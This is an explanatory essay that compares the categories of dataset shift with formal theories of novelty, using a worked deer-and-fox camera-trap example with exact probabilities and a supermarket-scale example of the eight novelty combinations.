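# Formal theories of novelty compared with the categories of dataset shift

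## The two vocabularies and an example to test them on

A machine learning system learns from past cases and then works on new ones. The new cases often come from a different source than the old ones, contrary to what textbook methods assume. For example, spammers change their style, a lens clouds over, or an unexpected animal walks past a camera. Researchers describe such changes in two ways. Those who study *dataset shift* compare the probability distribution behind the training cases with the one behind the cases in use, and ask which part has changed. Those who work on *formal theories of novelty* ask whether something new has appeared in the world, in the sensor data, or in the system's internal state.

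The two groups are often looking at the same event. A small example with exact numbers makes it much easier to examine whether the novelty theories can describe a change that distributions cannot capture or only rename familiar shifts.

### A camera that tells deer from foxes

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and use trained models to identify the species in the pictures. The models perform worse on pictures from new places. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test problems for models in changed conditions, includes camera traps because lighting, camera angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals differ drastically between cameras. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on camera-trap alert systems, calls such images a reference case of distribution shift.

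A much simpler, hypothetical camera identifies species from body size alone. Of the animals that pass, 60% are deer and 40% are foxes. In the images, 90% of the deer and 10% of the foxes look large; the other deer are young or far away. Using only two species is a reasonable simplification, because *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) reports that the two most frequent classes make up about 71% of the images at an average camera trap.

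| | Looks large | Looks small | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Fox | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| All animals | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

A probability distribution gives the share of cases in which each possible outcome occurs, and the shares add up to one. The four inner cells of the table give the probability of each pair of size and species. Together they form the *joint distribution*, written P(x, y), where x is the input (apparent size) and y is the label (species). For instance, deer that look large make up 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of all animals. Adding up each row or each column gives a *marginal distribution*, which covers one variable and ignores the other, so P(large) = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

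A *conditional distribution* covers one variable within a group that shares a value of the other. Among deer, the share that looks large is P(large|deer) = 0.9, where the bar reads "given". Turn the condition round and the number changes. Among the animals that look large, 0.54 out of 0.58 are deer, so P(deer|large) = 0.931; among those that look small, 0.06 out of 0.42 are, so P(deer|small) = 0.143. Either direction is enough to rebuild the joint distribution, because

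P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

This looks like bookkeeping, but the main categories of dataset shift come from asking which of these factors moved and which stayed put.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of values that it gives positive probability. For species the support is deer and fox, and for size it is large and small. A bear lies outside the support, so its probability is zero rather than just low.

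A *classifier* is a rule that takes an input and returns a label. The camera's classifier has learned "large means deer, small means fox". It mislabels deer that look small and foxes that look large, so it is wrong 0.06 + 0.04, or 10%, of the time. No other rule based on size alone does better; always answering "deer", for example, fails on the 40% that are foxes. The example treats these shares as known exactly. A real ecologist would have to estimate them from a finite set of labelled images, which matters a good deal for noticing a change but much less for saying what the change was.

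Novelty theorists also use the terms *agent* and *sensor*. An agent is a system that takes in observations, keeps some internal state and acts on what it finds. A classifier is a simple agent whose only action is to report a label. The agent observes the world through a sensor. In the example, the world is the animals and everything that is true of them, and the sensor is the camera together with the program that measures body size. The agent is the classifier, which receives only "large" or "small".

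### How dataset shift got its name

Statisticians have long known that how they gather a sample can distort its distribution, and they discussed the problem under headings such as selection bias and incomplete data. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of a 2000 paper on the special case in which the distribution of inputs (covariates, in statistical language) changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. This case can be corrected by weighting each training example according to how much more common its input is in use than in training. The term caught on, but the reason for it was not obvious. At a workshop in Tokyo some years later, Shun-ichi Amari asked why people called it covariate shift, and Shimodaira, who was in the audience, concluded that the attempt to indicate the context had failed.

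Shimodaira tells that story in the closing pages of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the book that gave the wider field its name. The book grew out of a workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Its editors, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, use "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and use, including covariate shift. Amos Storkey's opening chapter classifies these shifts by what has changed in the process that produces the data. His first example is a camera company that has written recognition software for its own cameras, wants to sell it for other makes, and needs to know whether the differences matter. Storkey returns to this problem at the end of the book, where he says that unless we know something about which shifts are possible, the training data could bear any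 relation to the new conditions, and would then be of no use.

The categories are still in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, sorts distribution shifts into covariate shift, label shift (the class frequencies change) and concept shift (the relation between inputs and labels changes).

### From unknown classes to a theory of novelty

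The novelty theories began with a criticism of how researchers test image classifiers. The usual test includes only classes that appeared in training. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues called this "closed set" and argued that most real vision problems are open, because images of unknown classes will turn up, and that "unknown" should always be a valid answer. Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form separates classes with a flat boundary. If it is trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds, it labels any image on the dogs' side of the boundary a dog, however far the image lies from the training images of dogs, so it labels a raccoon a dog.

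Unknown classes are only one way conditions can change. On 14 February 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called SAIL-ON to address others. The call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), uses "novelty" for situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. DARPA granted that open-set methods could pick out, for example, animal species missing from the training data, but said they did not help when the environment, the task or the goals changed during operation. The programme's aims included "an accurate and accepted theory of novelty", with measures of how hard each kind of novelty is for an AI system. Work began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), a news article from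 one of the participating universities. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete.

Two of the open-set researchers, Terrance Boult and Walter Scheirer, helped develop the theory. It appeared in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. A preprint from December of the same year, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), applies it to CartPole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright. In the preprint, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues complain that decades of work and thousands of papers on anomalies, unknown classes and out-of-distribution inputs had produced no consistent definition of "novel". They use the plural "theories" because the framework yields a theory of novelty for a particular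 task only after someone specifies what the world consists of, what the sensor passes on, and how to measure the difference between two states for that task. A book with the same main title, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024), collects the output of the programme's working group on novelty, with chapters on pole balancing, image classification, handwriting, text and the game of Monopoly.

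### New content or new names

People who work with both vocabularies disagree about how they relate. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, list the three standard shifts and say that instances belonging to no known class are "not explicitly included" among them. Their definitions do leave out such instances, because they consider only labels that occur in training. The omission depends largely on that restriction, since under the broad definition in the 2009 book, a joint distribution that gains a new label has also shifted.

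*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls adaptation to novelty a superset of adaptation to domain shift. It uses "domain shift" to mean that the same features occur with different frequencies, whereas novelty also includes changes in how an environment works. In its simulated grid world, for example, a door that used to open with a yellow key starts to need a blue one. But this change may still count as a distribution shift. According to *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), the standard approach in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, treats novelty as a distribution shift, either in the observations or in the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. The door fits that description well enough, because the probability that the yellow key opens it has dropped from one to zero.

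Boult and colleagues, who work on formal theories of novelty, concede that if a description of the world includes how often things occur, a change in those frequencies can be a novelty in the world even though no new object has appeared. So both vocabularies cover many of the same changes, and the argument is about the rest.

Theories of novelty may add the agent to what the categories of shift describe. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) treat novelty as relative to an agent and a task, because a change can make one strategy fail without affecting another. They started with command-line tasks that a language model could already solve, found an assumption on which a successful solution relied, such as a folder being writable, and made it false while keeping the task solvable. On one of their three task sets, the average success rate of seven models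 fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The drop is the same whether we call such a change a shift or a novelty, but the term may affect which questions we think to ask, because a description of how folders differ between training and use does not by itself show which agents relied on being able to write to a particular folder.

A fair test is to look for two situations that have the same distributions over x and y, in training and in use, but that the novelty theories describe differently. If no such pair exists, the novelty terms are at best convenient labels. If one does, a defender of distributions can still reply that the comparison left out a variable, such as the condition of the lens or the classifier's own output, and that including it makes the distributions differ. I think the real dispute is over how much the defender concedes by making this reply.

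### Six things that can happen to the camera

Suppose the classifier has learned its rule under the shares in the table, and then one of the following changes happens while everything else stays the same.

1. Deer fall from 60% to 20% of the animals, and foxes make up the other 80%. Each species looks as it always did.
2. Sizes come to overlap. Deer and foxes still pass in the old proportions, but now 60% of deer and 55% of foxes look large.
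3. Wolverines move in and become 10% of the animals. Half of them look large. Deer and foxes keep their old ratio to each other, which leaves them at 54% and 36%.
4. The lens fails, and every image comes out blank. The same animals go on walking past.
5. A disease spreads among the animals. It alters neither their images nor their species, nor how many of each pass the camera.
6. A software update makes the classifier flag familiar foxes as "unknown". The animals and their images are the same as before the update.

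Some of these changes are routine in the field. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* proposes a measure of how much the mix of species at a single camera changes from one period to the next, which is a less tidy version of the first change on the list. *WildIng* (2026) concerns models that learn in one region and then work in another. The two regions may share no species, which is a much larger change than one wolverine population. At real cameras, several changes also usually happen together. Vegetation, light and weather change along with the animals, and rare species appear in so few pictures that a shift in their numbers is hard to tell from a lack of data.

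## Describing a change as a dataset shift

Two of the six changes to the camera, the fall in the number of deer and the new overlap in sizes, involve only sizes and species, so they make good first cases for the dataset shift method. To apply it, we name the input x and the label y, decide which causes the other, and then find which factor of the joint distribution has changed. The answer to the last step depends on the first two.

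### Naming the variables and the causal direction

For the camera, x is apparent size and y is species. The choice of x and y can determine whether there is a shift at all. If the foxes grow white winter coats, there is a shift for a classifier that receives whole pictures, because the distribution of pictures changes. There is no shift for a classifier that receives only "large" or "small", because the distribution of sizes stays the same.

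The next step is to identify the causal direction. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terminology because researchers were using "covariate shift" to mean incompatible things. They sort problems by whether the inputs determine the label (x to y) or the label determines the inputs (y to x). Medical diagnosis usually runs from y to x, because the disease produces the symptoms. The camera problem also runs from y to x, because being a deer makes an animal look large. A model that predicts from rainfall and vegetation whether deer will visit a site would run from x to y.

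The causal direction is useful because a cause can often become more or less common without changing how it produces its effects. If deer become rarer, the remaining deer should look the same as before, so P(x|y) is a good candidate for the factor that stays constant. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives a medical example in which prevention makes an infection less common, but infected patients present in the same way as before.

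Some problems are harder to classify as x-to-y or y-to-x. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as an example of an x-to-y problem, arguing that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could just as well say that the theft of a card causes the strange purchases, which would make the problem y-to-x.

### The definitions

Moreno-Torres and colleagues keep the 2009 book's broad definition of dataset shift, P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y), where "test" is the literature's term for the conditions of use. They define three categories by which parts of the distribution change and which stay the same, though some shifts fit none of the three.

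| Category | Causal direction | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | x to y | P(x) | P(y given x) |
| Prior probability shift | y to x | P(y) | P(x given y) |
| Concept shift | x to y | P(y given x) | P(x) |
| Concept shift | y to x | P(x given y) | P(y) |
| Other shifts | x to y | P(x) and P(y given x) | Neither factor |
| Other shifts | y to x | P(y) and P(x given y) | Neither factor |

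By their rule, covariate shift occurs only in x-to-y problems and prior probability shift only in y-to-x problems. They say researchers usually ignore the shifts in the last two rows because these are rarer and, more importantly, so hard that they considered them "impossible to solve".

The paper added to the confusion. Its concluding summary describes prior probability shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) unchanged, which contradicts its own definition. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift, another name for prior probability shift, in the same mistaken way. If P(y) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, P(x) must have changed too, so this version of label shift is a covariate shift that alters the class frequencies. When deer become rarer, P(deer|large) changes, as the calculation below shows. The mistake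 is easy to make because what makes an animal a deer has not changed.

The arrival of a new class is also difficult to describe as a dataset shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual formula for label shift, in which P(x|y) stays unchanged, but its example is a class that was absent from training and so had no P(x|y) that could stay unchanged.

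The categories of dataset shift are still in everyday use well outside image recognition. In *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift*, Huang, Qin and Huang (2026) combine detailed records from one study with summary statistics from another whose population may differ. They treat covariate shift and prior probability shift as special cases of one statistical model, and apply the first to income data and the second to housing data.

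### Fewer deer

In the first change to the camera, deer fall from 60% to 20% of the animals. This is prior probability shift because the problem runs from y to x, and P(y) has changed while P(x|y) has not.

The category comes with a correction. A classifier that reports probabilities has learned P(y|x) under the old class frequencies, and Bayes' rule converts these into the probabilities under the new ones:

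P_test(y|x) ∝ P_train(y|x) × P_test(y) / P_train(y).

The symbol ∝ means that the results have to be rescaled to add up to one. For an animal that looks large, the old probabilities were 0.931 for deer and 0.069 for fox. Deer are now a third as common, which gives 0.931 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.310. Foxes are twice as common, which gives 0.069 × 0.8/0.4 = 0.138. After rescaling, P(deer|large) = 0.310/(0.310 + 0.138) = 0.692. The same calculation lowers P(deer|small) from 0.143 to 0.027.

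The camera's answers do not change, because a large-looking animal is still more likely to be a deer than a fox. Its error rate also stays at 10%, but only because it misreads one in ten of both deer and foxes. The adjustment would change the answers if deer fell below 10% of the animals. At 5%, for example, P(deer|large) is 0.32, so the best policy is to answer "fox" every time.

The formula requires the new class frequencies, which are unknown. Under prior probability shift, unlabelled pictures are enough to work them out. The share of animals that look large has dropped to 26%. If p is the new share of deer, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p = (0.26 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2.

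A popular alternative estimates the class frequencies iteratively. It averages the classifier's probabilities over the new pictures to get a first estimate, adjusts the probabilities to match, and repeats until the estimate settles. For the camera, the estimated share of deer goes from 60% to 35%, 26%, 22% and finally 20%.

### Sizes that overlap

In the second change, 60% of deer and 55% of foxes look large. The share of large-looking animals is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.58, the same as before, and the share of deer is also unchanged. Both conditional distributions have changed, so this counts as concept shift whichever way the causation runs.

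| | Before | Fewer deer | Overlapping sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer among all animals | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Large-looking among all animals | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Large-looking among deer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Large-looking among foxes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Deer among large-looking | 0.931 | 0.692 | 0.621 |
| Deer among small-looking | 0.143 | 0.027 | 0.571 |
| Error of the learned rule | 10% | 10% | 46% |

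The learned rule now misclassifies foxes that look large, which are 22% of all animals, and deer that look small, which are another 24%. Its error rises from 10% to 46%, but a monitor that tracks only the sizes would detect no change. Answering "deer" every time would do slightly better, with an error of 40%.

No calculation on unlabelled pictures can correct this, because their distribution has not changed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) conclude in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that any response to concept shift must include a new phase of learning, for instance from newly labelled examples.

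Concept shift can also occur without changing which label is best. "Deer" is the best label for a large-looking animal both before and after the overlap, but it is right 93% of the time before and 62% after. Some theories of learning cannot express this, because they assume each input has a single correct label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the label for a given input vary at random, which also allows for hidden causes and labelling mistakes. Its aim is to bound the error in use by the error in training plus a measure of the shift.

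### Weighting for new inputs

The weights that correct for covariate shift are

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x).

The weights w(x) = P_test(x)/P_train(x) work because P(y|x) is the same in training and in use. Multiplying the training distribution by w(x) therefore gives exactly the joint distribution in use, P(y|x) P_test(x), so we can estimate the error in use from labelled training examples alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe this for cross-validation, the usual method of estimating a model's error by testing it on held-back parts of the training data.

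Suppose the camera's motion trigger begins to miss half of the animals that look small, whatever their species. Of every 100 animals that pass, the camera now records 79: 54 deer and 4 foxes that look large, and 3 deer and 18 foxes that look small. P(deer|large) is still 54/58, and P(deer|small) is still 3/21. Large-looking animals make up 73.4% of the pictures instead of 58%, so they get a weight of 1.27, and small-looking ones get 0.63. The weighted training error is 0.04 × 1.27 + 0.06 × 0.63, or about 8.9%, which matches the actual error rate of 7 misidentified animals out of 79.

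The example is a problem for the causal rule. Species causes size, so by the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues the faulty trigger cannot cause a covariate shift. Both P(y) and P(x|y) have changed, so the shift is one of those they call impossible to solve, yet a simple weighting solves it. I think it is better to define the categories only by which factor stays the same, and to use the causal direction as a reason to expect a particular factor to stay the same. Dirk Tasche, who has worked out much of the mathematics of these categories, defines them this way.

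Whether a change is covariate shift also depends on how much detail x contains. If the camera measures exact body length, and more animals of middling length start to pass while the share of deer at each length stays the same, the change is covariate shift in length. But if the classifier receives only "large" or "small", the group of large-looking animals now contains more of the lengths at which foxes are common, so P(deer|large) falls and the change is no longer covariate shift. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that every covariate shift within the range of the training data remains one under a coarser input only if that input predicts the label as well as the full input does. Prior probability shift remains prior probability shift under any coarser input, because if the distribution of lengths among deer stays the same, so does the proportion of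 deer that look large.

### Whether covariate shift moves the best boundary

If all mistakes are equally bad, covariate shift cannot move the optimal decision boundary, the point where the best label switches from one class to the other. The best label for a given x is the one with the highest P(y|x), and covariate shift by definition changes how often x occurs but not P(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that covariate shift can move the boundary.

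Their example has one numerical input and two classes. In training, the inputs of the two classes follow bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, and the best boundary is halfway between them, at 0. In use, the second curve is centred on 0.5. If each curve still describes one class and the classes are equally common, the best boundary does move to −0.5, but P(y|x) also changes. At x = −0.25, for example, the probability of the second class rises from 0.18 to 0.73. Because the distribution of inputs within the second class has changed, the example is a concept shift in a y-to-x problem.

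Covariate shift can increase a classifier's error without moving the best decision boundary. It can make difficult inputs more common, which raises the error of even the best possible classifier. It can also bring more inputs from a region where training data were sparse and the classifier learned a poor rule.

This limits what weighting can do for training, as opposed to estimating error. Storkey argues that if a model can represent the true P(y|x), a change in P(x) gives no reason to fit it differently. Weighting helps when the model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters matches the true relation. Shimodaira's original paper addresses this case. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights make it fit best where the new inputs lie. For a model that could represent the curve, the weights mostly add noise, because a few heavily weighted examples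 dominate the fit. The camera's classifier has a separate answer for each size, so it gains nothing from weighting.

### When the pictures fit more than one category

So far, the example has specified which factor changed. An ecologist who has only new, unlabelled pictures sees just that the share of large-looking animals has dropped from 58% to 26%. If this is prior probability shift, deer now make up 20% of the animals. If it is covariate shift, P(deer|large) and P(deer|small) are still 0.931 and 0.143, and the share of deer is 0.26 × 0.931 + 0.74 × 0.143, or about 35%. Both explanations fit the pictures perfectly, and more unlabelled pictures would not show which is correct.

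Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, states the general point that two joint distributions with the same distribution of inputs cannot be told apart from inputs alone. Choosing between them takes other information, such as causal knowledge, which here favours the 20%, or a sample of new labels. If an expert identified the species in a few dozen of the new large-looking pictures, the labels would soon show whether about 69% or about 93% of such pictures were deer.

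Covariate shift and prior probability shift can also overlap. González and colleagues give the case of two classes whose inputs never coincide, as if every deer looked large and every fox looked small. A fall in the number of deer then leaves both P(x|y) and P(y|x) unchanged, so it meets both definitions. They avoid the overlap by requiring that P(x|y) change in covariate shift. The choice of category makes little practical difference here, since the corrections for both leave the classifier unchanged.

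In less tidy cases, correcting for the wrong category can cause large errors. González and colleagues measured such errors when estimating the share of positive reviews in batches of Amazon reviews of books and electronics. One method averages a classifier's probabilities, which is correct if P(y|x) has not changed. Another uses the stepwise adjustment described above, which assumes that P(x|y) has not changed. When the share of positive reviews was 50 percentage points higher in use than in training, averaging was off by a mean of 16 points and the stepwise adjustment by 2.4.

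They then kept the share of positive reviews at one half, trained only on electronics reviews and tested only on book reviews. Averaging was now off by 6.5 points and the stepwise adjustment by 20. They count this as covariate shift, which assumes that the same words predict the same rating for both kinds of product. That assumption is probably only roughly true. When the mix of products and the share of positive reviews changed together, the stepwise adjustment usually did better again. No method they tested handled every type of shift, and they know of no general way to identify the type reliably.

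### Shifts that combine

If we cannot tell covariate shift from prior probability shift, it is tempting to allow for both at once. *Factorizable joint shift*, which He and colleagues proposed in 2021, does so. It requires only that

P_test(x, y) / P_train(x, y) = u(x) v(y),

where u depends on the input alone and v on the label alone. If v is constant this is covariate shift, and if u is constant it is prior probability shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, building on work by Dong and colleagues, shows that every such shift amounts to a prior probability shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round. The result also covers labels that are numbers instead of classes.

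If deer fall to 20% and the trigger also fails, the pictures are 28.6% large-looking deer, 12.7% large-looking foxes, 1.6% small-looking deer and 57.1% small-looking foxes. Both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change, but the odds ratio does not. Before the changes, the odds of deer against fox were 13.5 to 1 for a large-looking animal and 1 to 6 for a small-looking one, a ratio of 81. The odds are now 2.25 to 1 and 1 to 36, which is still a ratio of 81. Factorizable joint shift always preserves this ratio in a table with two sizes and two species. The overlap in sizes reduces it from 81 to about 1.2, so no combination of covariate and prior probability shift can produce that change. This agrees with Tasche (2022), *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, which shows that with two classes, a shift that leaves both P(x) and P(y) unchanged is never factorizable.

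The extra freedom makes it impossible to recover the new class frequencies from unlabelled pictures. If 26% of animals look large, one factorizable joint shift fits with 20% deer, another with 35%, and another with 50%. Tasche shows that with two classes, some such shift fits every share strictly between zero and one, and advises caution in using the method He et al. proposed for estimating the shift without labels.

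Tasche prefers another generalisation, *sparse joint shift*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022. It allows the labels and a few features to shift together, and assumes that P(x|y) stays the same within each group that shares the same values of those features. For example, a test for an infection may be more accurate in one population than in another, but equally accurate in both for people of the same age group and sex. We can then apply the prior probability correction to each group separately and combine the results. This usually gives a definite answer without new labels, if we know which features define the groups.

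### Sorting shifts by what caused them

Besides covariate shift and prior probability shift, Storkey's 2009 classification covers sample selection bias, imbalanced data, source component shift and domain shift, which is a change in how the inputs are measured.

*Sample selection bias* arises when some cases are more likely than others to get into the training set. Lenders, for example, learn who repays only from the applicants they gave loans to. Moreno-Torres and colleagues argue that selection is a cause of shift, not a type of shift, and they work out which causes lead to which types. Selection that ignores both x and y produces no shift. If it depends only on x, it can produce covariate shift, as the faulty trigger did, and if it depends only on y, it can produce prior probability shift. Selection that depends on both can produce any of the categories. To correct for selection bias, we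 may have to model the selection itself, as the economist James Heckman did by estimating who gets into the sample and using the result in the model of the outcome.

Knowing the cause of a shift can also rule out some differences between training data and data in use. Selection only removes cases, so it cannot produce training inputs that never occur in use, though covariate shift allows them.

*Imbalanced data*, in Storkey's sense, is a shift that someone makes on purpose. An ecologist who has thousands of pictures of deer and very few of foxes may discard most of the deer pictures to make training easier. This is a prior probability shift in which the class frequencies are known for both the training and test data, so the Bayes adjustment corrects for it exactly.

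*Source component shift* occurs when the data come from several sources whose proportions change. Storkey suggests that it may be the most common shift. González and colleagues describe a case from ecology, in which researchers count plankton in broad groups because there are too many species to count separately. When a group grows, often only one of its species has multiplied, which changes the group's typical appearance. They point out that if the researchers had labelled the species, this would be an ordinary prior probability shift.

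The same thing can happen with the camera. Suppose distance doesn't affect how large a deer looks, so the 10% of deer that look small are all fawns. Suppose also that in summer fawns make up 30% of deer, while deer remain 60% of the animals. With the labels "deer" and "fox", P(x|y) changes but P(y) doesn't, so this is concept shift. With the labels "adult deer", "fawn" and "fox", only P(y) changes. Under the first description, the Bayes adjustment has no change in P(y) to correct for, so P(deer|small) stays at the outdated 0.143. Under the second, the adjustment gives the correct value of 0.333, as long as the ecologist knows how common fawns have become.

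## Describing a change as novelty in the world, the observation or the agent

The summer fawns counted as either concept shift or prior probability shift, depending on which labels the ecologist used. The novelty framework of Boult and colleagues also depends on such choices, and it requires many more than specifying x and y.

### What a theory of novelty specifies

The framework starts from a task, such as labelling the animals that pass a camera. An evaluator, who knows more about the world than the agent does, then specifies seven things.

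| Choice | Symbol | One possible choice for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| World space: the states the world can be in, as far as the task is concerned | W | The species and body length of the passing animal |
| Perceptual operator: all sensing and processing outside the agent | π | The camera and the program that measures size |
| Observation space: everything the operator can deliver | O | "Large", "small" or no reading |
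| Agent states: the internal states the agent can be in | S | "Deer", "fox" and perhaps "unknown" |
| Experience record: the world states met up to time t | E_t | The ecologist's list of every animal that has passed |
| Dissimilarity functions: how unlike two states are, in the world and as observed | D_w, D_o | 0 for the same species or reading, 1 for a different one |
| Thresholds: how much dissimilarity makes a state novel | δ_w, δ_o | 0.5 for both |

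(Boult and colleagues write the perceptual operator as a script P, which is easy to confuse with a probability.)

The world space can be small, covering only the region that matters for the task or even a finite list of items. The observation, x = π(w), usually contains less information than the world state w. If the camera points north, two nights that differ only in what happened south of it produce the same pictures.

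Where we draw the line between the operator and the agent is partly a choice. In the table, the size-measuring program is part of the operator, so a bug in it changes the observations. If we counted the program as part of the agent, the same bug would change only how the agent handles its observations.

The dissimilarity functions depend on the task. Two states can differ in many ways and still have a dissimilarity of zero if those differences don't matter for the task. The functions' values are never negative, but they do not have to satisfy the other mathematical rules for distances. Boult and colleagues avoid the word "distance" because human judgements of similarity do not follow those rules. An evaluator could base the functions on a statistical measure, a biological family tree, or a mixture of the two.

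Changing any of the seven items produces a different theory, so every task has infinitely many theories of novelty. In the 2024 book by Boult and colleagues, each domain chapter therefore defines its own dissimilarity functions, then reports experiments that test the theory's predictions.

### The three definitions

Suppose the world is in state w′ at time t, and the experience record E_{t−1} contains every earlier state. Boult and colleagues define three kinds of novelty.

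**World novelty:** min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, where the minimum is over all w in E_{t−1}.

**Observation novelty:** min D_o(w, w′) > δ_o, where the minimum is again over all w in E_{t−1}.

**Agent novelty:** f_t(x, s) lies in N, where x = π(w′).

Under the first definition, a new state is a world novelty if its dissimilarity to even the closest state in the record exceeds the threshold. A single close match is enough to make the state familiar, however much it differs from the rest of the record.

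The second definition works the same way, except that D_o applies the perceptual operator to the states before comparing them, so it measures how much their sensor readings differ.

The third definition depends on the agent's internal state, not on the record or a threshold set by the evaluator. The function f_t is the agent's *state recognition function*, which takes the observation x and the agent's current state s and returns its next state. It also returns an action, which the definition does not use. N is the set of internal states that amount to "this is new". It includes any state the agent has for flagging unknown inputs, and it can include a crash. N is empty for the classifier that answers only "deer" or "fox", so nothing is ever an agent novelty for it.

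An example shows how much depends on D_w. Suppose the record contains a fox, a fawn and a doe with body lengths of 70, 90 and 150 cm. An 80 cm badger passes, followed by a 210 cm stag. One evaluator measures dissimilarity as the difference in body length, with a threshold of 40 cm. Another considers only species.

| | Closest length in the record | World novelty by length? | World novelty by species? |
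|---|---|---|---|
| Badger, 80 cm | 10 cm away | No | Yes |
| Stag, 210 cm | 60 cm away | Yes | No |

The evaluators agree about every fact but disagree about which animal is new, and neither is wrong. Checking whether animals still fit in the frame requires the first theory, and compiling a list of species requires the second. A report that an agent "met a novelty" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the dissimilarity function and the threshold.

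Novelty is also temporary. Once the first badger is in the record, the next one has a dissimilarity of zero by species and is no longer novel. In the preprint, Boult and colleagues compare the new state with the record up to and including time t. Taken literally, this means the record already contains the new state, so nothing could ever be novel. The conference version avoids this by ending the record at t − 1.

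### Whose record, which sensor and what counts as noticing

Boult and colleagues stress that the experience record is external to the agent and lists the world states the agent has met, whether or not the agent remembers them. If the camera deletes its pictures every Sunday, deer do not become novel again on Monday. Only an evaluator with access to both the record and D_w can establish that something is a world novelty. The agent never sees the world directly and rarely stores all its inputs, so it can only approximate these judgements.

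A familiar scene can become an observation novelty if the sensor changes. Boult and colleagues give the example of a transmission glitch that corrupts the image of a static scene the agent has already viewed. The world has not changed, but the sensor has never delivered such an image. To identify this kind of novelty, the evaluator needs to know what the sensor delivered in the past, so a list of animals is not enough.

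In the preprint version of the framework, the perceptual operator itself varies over time. In the conference version, the sensor's settings are part of the world state, so the record includes them. A dirty lens is then a change in the world state, and it counts as a world novelty if D_w takes the lens into account. An evaluator who wants to separate sensor faults from events in front of the sensor has to choose a D_w that ignores the sensor's settings.

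If the agent mistakes a new thing for a familiar one, there is no agent novelty, because the observation led to a known internal state, even though it was the wrong one. For example, when a classifier confidently calls a badger a fox, it has made a mistake about a world novelty, but no agent novelty has occurred. Conversely, if it flags an ordinary fox as unknown, the fox is an agent novelty.

### The eight combinations

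The three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. For example, a supermarket scale might identify fruit with a camera and report "unknown item" when it fails to recognise something. The evaluator might count a new variety of fruit as a world novelty and ignore the state of the lens.

| World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
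| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | The shop's first dragon fruit looks unlike anything before it, and the scale reports "unknown item" |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | The scale takes the dragon fruit for a beetroot |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | A new apple looks just like an old variety, but the scale reports "unknown item" |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | The scale takes the new apple for the old variety |
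| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | A thumbprint on the lens blurs a banana, and the scale reports "unknown item" |
| No | Yes | No | Faux and ignored | The scale recognises the banana despite the thumbprint |
| No | No | Yes | Faux | The lens is clean, but the scale reports an ordinary banana as "unknown item" |
| No | No | No | No novelty | The scale recognises an ordinary banana |

Some of the names are misleading because they describe only whether the agent flagged something as new, not whether its answer was right. "Ignored" sounds like a failure, and it is one for the dragon fruit, but the shop wants the scale to ignore the thumbprint and recognise the banana.

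The term "faux novelty" covers two different problems. A thumbprint on the lens makes the picture really unusual, and someone should clean the lens. If the lens is already clean, the fault is in the scale's software. Reporting only a single rate of "faux novelty" mixes the two problems.

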